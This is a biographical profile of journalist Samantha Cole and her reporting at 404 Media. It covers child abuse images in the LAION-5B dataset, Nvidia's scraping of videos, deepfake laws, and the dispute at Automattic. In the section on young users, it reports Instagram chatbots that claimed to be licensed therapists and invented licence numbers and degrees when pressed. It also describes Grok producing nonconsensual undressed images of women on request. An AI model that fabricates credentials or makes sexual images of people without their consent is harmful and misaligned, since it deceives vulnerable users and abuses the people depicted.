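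The founders also do most of the chores. In 2025 Maiberg answered customers' emails, Koebler posted the merchandise, Cox managed the podcast and fixed technical faults, and Cole organised events and parties. At launch she had also planned to run a newsletter. In 404 Media's *Two Year Subscriber Bonanza* (2025), she said the four were doing the work of every department at a big media company, including advertising and social media, which she would never have worked on at Motherboard. She had earlier mentioned ten- or twelve-hour working days, but said they felt different when she owned the company.

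Maiberg said in the same episode that expanding responsibly had been much harder than he expected, both legally and practically. He had once imagined slowly rebuilding something like Motherboard. By 2025 neither he nor Koebler wanted to go back to managing a large staff, because they were enjoying reporting again. The company is therefore small partly by choice, which limits how many other journalists the model can employ.

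A year later Koebler wrote in 404 Media's *Behind the Blog* that the venture was "extremely working". The company marked its third anniversary in September 2026 with a live podcast recording and a party in New York, both of which sold out.

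## What has Cole reported at 404 Media, and what is Cole's role now?

At 404 Media, Cole still writes about pornography, consent and online platforms, and she now also covers the companies that build generative AI. When On the Media asked in September 2024 what the site had achieved in its first year, she named two of her own stories about AI training data. One was about images of child abuse in a widely used dataset, and the other was about Nvidia's mass collection of online video. She has since covered the official response to deepfakes, the harm that chatbots may do to vulnerable people, and a long dispute at the company behind WordPress.com.

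### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a dataset of more than five billion links to pictures on the open web, paired with captions. (In the radio interview transcript, Cole calls it a "large language model", which is an error.) The nonprofit LAION compiled it with funding from Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reported that LAION had withdrawn the dataset after researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material in it. Outside checks had confirmed 1,008 of them.

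Stanford researchers made the discovery. David Thiel, the study's lead author, began work that September after a tip from someone else in the field, according to Fortune (2023). His team compared hashes, which are short digital fingerprints, to look for matches between the dataset and known abuse images. A cryptographic hash finds exact copies of a file, while a perceptual hash also finds resized or slightly altered copies. The team also analysed the images themselves. Some of the known material came from mainstream social media and popular adult video sites, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

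Because the dataset contains links, anyone who trains a model on it must first download the pictures. Thiel told 404 Media that people who had downloaded the full set "absolutely" had illegal images, unless they had taken extraordinary precautions. In his paper, the researchers were more cautious about the effect on the models. A model can combine the concepts of sexual activity and children without being trained on such a picture, so the abuse images may not have changed its output drastically. The researchers thought the images probably had some influence, and worried that repeated copies would reinforce the likenesses of particular victims.

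Cole's article added evidence from public chats on LAION's Discord server that the organisation's leaders had known since 2021 that such material might end up in their datasets. When a researcher asked how LAION handled illegal data, its lead engineer, Richard Vencu, replied that they had tried to remove it but "there's no guarantee all of them are out". Thiel told Fortune he had the impression that enthusiasts without much safety experience had built the dataset. The chats suggest that inexperience was only part of the explanation, although LAION's leaders may not have known that illegal images were actually present.

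The Stanford study was the main reason LAION withdrew its LAION-5B dataset, though questions from 404 Media may have hurried the decision. Stanford had shared the study with 404 Media before publication, and LAION then told the site that it was withdrawing LAION-5B and a smaller dataset out of "an abundance of caution". Cole overstated her story's effect when she told On the Media that it "resulted in that getting taken down", since the story was already reporting the removal.

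LAION released a new version of the dataset the following year. It removed 2,236 links after checking them against lists from partners including the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024). LAION called the figure an upper bound because many of those links were probably already dead. Cleaning the dataset could not change models that companies had already trained on the old version.

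### Nvidia's video collection

The second story, *Leaked Documents Show Nvidia Scraping ‘A Human Lifetime’ of Videos Per Day*, appeared on 5 August 2024. Cole drew on internal emails, Slack messages and documents, and on an anonymous former employee, to report that Nvidia staff had collected videos from YouTube, Netflix and elsewhere for a project called Cosmos. The company wanted a video model for its 3D world generator, self-driving car systems and "digital human" products. Some employees asked whether they could legally use YouTube videos, or datasets that academics had compiled for research. Managers told them that the highest levels of the company had approved it.

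The leak showed that Nvidia had compiled more than 38.5 million video addresses and downloaded 100,000 YouTube videos in two weeks, according to PetaPixel's *Nvidia Used Videos From Netflix and YouTube to Build AI Model* (2024). It also used a collection of 130 million YouTube videos whose terms allowed only academic research. Willison (2024), a software developer who discussed Cole's article on his blog, noted that staff downloaded videos through a rotating set of Amazon internet addresses. He was not at all surprised that a company had scraped unlicensed data, but he was fascinated by the detail about what the people who train models care about.

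Nvidia said it was "in full compliance with the letter and the spirit of copyright law" and argued that fair use covers training models. YouTube considers such scraping a violation of its policies, and Netflix's terms also forbid it. A company can break a website's terms without infringing copyright, so the documents are strong evidence of what Nvidia did but much weaker evidence that it broke the law. Proof News' *Nvidia Scrapes YouTube, Eyes Netflix, Discovery to Train New Video Model* described the same project, also drawing on Nvidia's Slack messages and internal documents. That supports Cole's account, though both publications may have relied on the same leak.

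Within weeks, the YouTube creator David Millette filed a class action accusing Nvidia of unjust enrichment and unfair competition, 404 Media reported. The owners of three more YouTube channels, including H3H3 Productions, sued on 26 November 2025. Their complaint accused Nvidia of illegally bypassing YouTube's protective measures and cited the internal messages that 404 Media had published, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Faces Class Action Over Scraping YouTube to Train AI* (2025). Cole's statement that her story led directly to a lawsuit is therefore better supported than her claim about LAION.

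### Deepfakes reach the courts

Cole has also continued to report on sexual deepfakes, which she first described in 2017. In spring 2025 she wrote that MrDeepFakes, which 404 Media called the biggest site of its kind, said it was shutting down for good. The trade continued, and in September 2026 she covered New York's seizure of 12 websites that carried sexual deepfakes of celebrities. The district attorney, Alvin Bragg, said the sites contained the likenesses of 1,200 people, according to 404 Media.

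The same month, Cole reported the first sentencing under the Take It Down Act, a federal law that makes it a crime to publish intimate images without the subject's consent, including images made with AI. James Strahler received 15 years in prison. His crimes involved real sexual images as well as fabricated ones, and threats of violence against many victims, so his sentence is a poor guide to what someone would get for a deepfake alone.

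The Act also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request, and Congress gave them until May 2026 to comply. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, discussed this rule with Cole in Science Friday's *Deepfakes Are Everywhere. What Can We Do?* (2026) and objected that it leaves victims to monitor the internet for pictures of themselves. Sexual images of children were already illegal before the Act.

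On 2 September 2025 Cole reported that Michigan had become the 48th state to enact a law on deepfakes. Violations can bring jail time, and some can be felonies. Legislators have done a lot since Cole's DeepNude article in 2019, but protection is less uniform than the count of 48 suggests. Four months after the Michigan report, Farid said that some states made sexual deepfakes illegal and others did not.

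### What Cole would do about them

Cole and Farid recorded the programme in January 2026, when people were using Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to undress women in photographs. A woman would post a holiday photograph, and a stranger would reply telling Grok to put her in a transparent bikini or make her bend over. The result then appeared publicly under her post. Cole said that making a deepfake had once taken a powerful gaming computer, a little coding skill and most of a night, but now took only a phone and one picture of a face.

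She put only part of the blame on AI and Elon Musk, who owns X. She said Twitter, as X was called before he bought it, had been slow to remove abusive images long before anyone could generate them, and that Musk's company had then gutted its moderation. Farid added that the Grok problem was preventable, because many of the same instructions did not work in ChatGPT or Google's Gemini.

Cole's immediate proposal was for app stores to enforce their rules. Apple bans pornography apps and is strict about many others that touch on sexuality, yet it still offered the Grok app, where she said people were making even worse images than on X. She thought Apple should at least suspend the app until the company behind it had cleaned it up. Asked why Apple had not, she said she assumed it was because the richest man in the world owned Grok. Farid said he had heard people call X "too big to ban".

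This position is consistent with having opposed FOSTA-SESTA, because sex workers had chosen to advertise online, and the women in Grok's pictures had not consented to them. Farid proposed going further than app stores by suing the companies that make harmful products and pressing advertisers and payment firms to stop doing business with the sites.

Her longer-term answer was education. She thought "we could get somewhere" in 10 to 15 years if adults talked to children early about consent, bodily autonomy and other people's pictures. She also wanted to reduce the stigma attached to sex workers, because she thought a sexual deepfake works as a weapon only where people despise women for being sexual. Her argument has some merit, since victims told her they had lost job opportunities, and an employer who didn't look down on a woman for a sexual picture would have no reason to reject her. But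 less stigma would not give victims back control over their own images, and victims also told Cole they most wanted the pictures to stop spreading. She accepted that her plan would not help people now, and that good laws and technical safeguards were needed too.

### Chatbots and young users

In spring 2025 Cole reported on chatbots that Instagram users had built with AI Studio and that claimed to be licensed therapists. When pressed for credentials, the bots invented licence numbers, practices and degrees. Anyone could repeat this test, so it is good evidence that the bots gave false answers, though it cannot show how many people believed them.

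Instagram soon blocked under-18s from AI Studio. Cole's report on the change linked it to Wall Street Journal investigations, so her therapist story does not deserve the main credit. In August 2025, she reported for 404 Media that 44 attorneys general had warned chatbot companies in an open letter that they would "answer for it" if they knowingly harmed children.

She has also written several articles about chatbots and suicide. One covered a lawsuit by the parents of a teenager who had died, which the New York Times had reported first. Another described a study in which ChatGPT answered some high-risk questions about suicide but tended to avoid answering therapeutic ones directly, even a harmless request for the best online resources. In September 2026 she wrote about Austin, who died at 40 after allegedly coming to rely on ChatGPT emotionally, and his former partner Megan, who wanted to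 warn others. Such accounts can reveal a danger that companies have missed, but they cannot establish how much a chatbot contributed to a death.

### Age checks and the adult industry

Age verification laws require websites to check that visitors are adults before showing them sexual material. Most states with these laws apply them only to sites where at least a third of the content is sexual. In August 2025 Cole reported that Wyoming and South Dakota had left out that threshold, which could force many kinds of sites besides pornographic ones to check their visitors' ages. She had a similar concern about FOSTA-SESTA, that a law aimed at one kind of site would change many others. This time she could point to a specific difference in the laws' wording, though their reach in practice depends on enforcement.

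Cole also uses her knowledge of the adult industry to find stories elsewhere. When the publisher Valnet bought the video game site Polygon in 2025, she reported that Valnet's founder, Hassan Youssef, had earlier co-founded the pornography company Brazzers. Later that year she went through the sentencing papers of Michael Pratt, the ringleader of the GirlsDoPorn operation. In the filings, Pratt's attorney pointed to an abusive father, ADHD, his co-conspirators, the pornography industry and the victims.

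### The dispute at Automattic

Cole's longest-running business story at 404 Media concerns Automattic, which owns WordPress.com, and its chief executive, Matt Mullenweg. In autumn 2024 she reported that WordPress.org had begun requiring users to declare that they were not affiliated with the web hosting company WP Engine before they could log in. 404 Media reported that employees described paranoia and fear inside Automattic. Mullenweg offered staff money to leave and threatened to fire anyone who talked to the press. The next year, after layoffs, employees found that an internal platform had watermarks that could identify anyone who leaked a screenshot.

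In September 2026, Mullenweg announced in company-wide Slack messages, which 404 Media saw, that the board had put him on leave. He said its members had "conspired" behind his back, and soon claimed to be back in control. The messages are good evidence of what he told his staff, but not of a conspiracy. They also show that Cole was still getting exclusives from workers, as she and her colleagues had at Motherboard. The threats and watermarks help explain why such workers might ask her not to name them.

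### Cole on the risks of AI

Cole's public comments on AI mostly concern harm that is already happening. In the On the Media interview, she said that AI was "chipping away at the way we use the Internet" and making authentic work harder to find. On Science Friday, she talked about abuse and about women who stop posting because a stranger might alter their pictures. When the host asked what she expected next, she said she had more or less given up predicting it. She did not discuss alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) or the possibility that AI could cause a global catastrophe in either interview.

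On 11 September 2026, Cole shared the byline of *Behind the Blog: How to Talk About AI Doom*, an instalment of a column in which 404 Media staff discuss their week. The instalment covered "AI doomers", posts about the September 11 attacks, and Barbie. The joint byline doesn't show whether Cole wrote the part about doomers.

### Awards

Cole's Writers Guild nomination was for "Pornhub Doesn't Care", a Motherboard article she wrote with Emanuel Maiberg. It was one of four nominees for digital news, according to Writers Guild of America, East's *2021 Writers Guild Awards* (2021). The Guild announced the nomination on 3 February 2021, so biographies that date it to 2020 are using the year of the work. Writers Guild of America, East's *The 72nd Annual Writers Guild Awards*, which covers the 2020 ceremony, does not list her among the digital news nominees.

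She and Maiberg lost to Aymann Ismail of Slate, who won for "The Store That Called the Cops on George Floyd" at the online ceremony on 21 March 2021, according to Writers Guild of America, East's *The 73rd Annual Writers Guild Awards*. In 2024 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, gave its award for fearless journalism to 404 Media as a whole.

### Her work in late 2026

Cole remains one of 404 Media's four owners, and its home page still listed her as a founder on 30 November 2026. She reports, writes newsletters and takes part in the podcast. In 2024 she worked on an episode with Susanna Gibson, a former candidate for Virginia's House of Delegates who began campaigning against non-consensual intimate imagery after becoming a target of it. In September 2026 she worked on another with Sherry Turkle, whose new book is about intimacy with machines. Cole has also organised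 the company's events, and her name comes first on its account of the third-anniversary celebrations.

That autumn, she wrote about a Guitar Center contest to open for Ed Sheeran, whose apparently unmoderated page filled up with pro-Palestinian videos and fart jokes. In a 1 October newsletter, *'Everything but censorship'*, Cole (2026) looked at the state of student journalism in light of a sexual assault case at Cornell University. Later that month, Marissa Mayer, the former head of Yahoo who now runs a chatbot company, drew attention online for using AI to list the things she loves about her daughter. In *Marissa Mayer Can’t Keep Pretending 'Gender Doesn't Matter'*, Cole (2026) considered Mayer's comments about women in technology more worth discussing.
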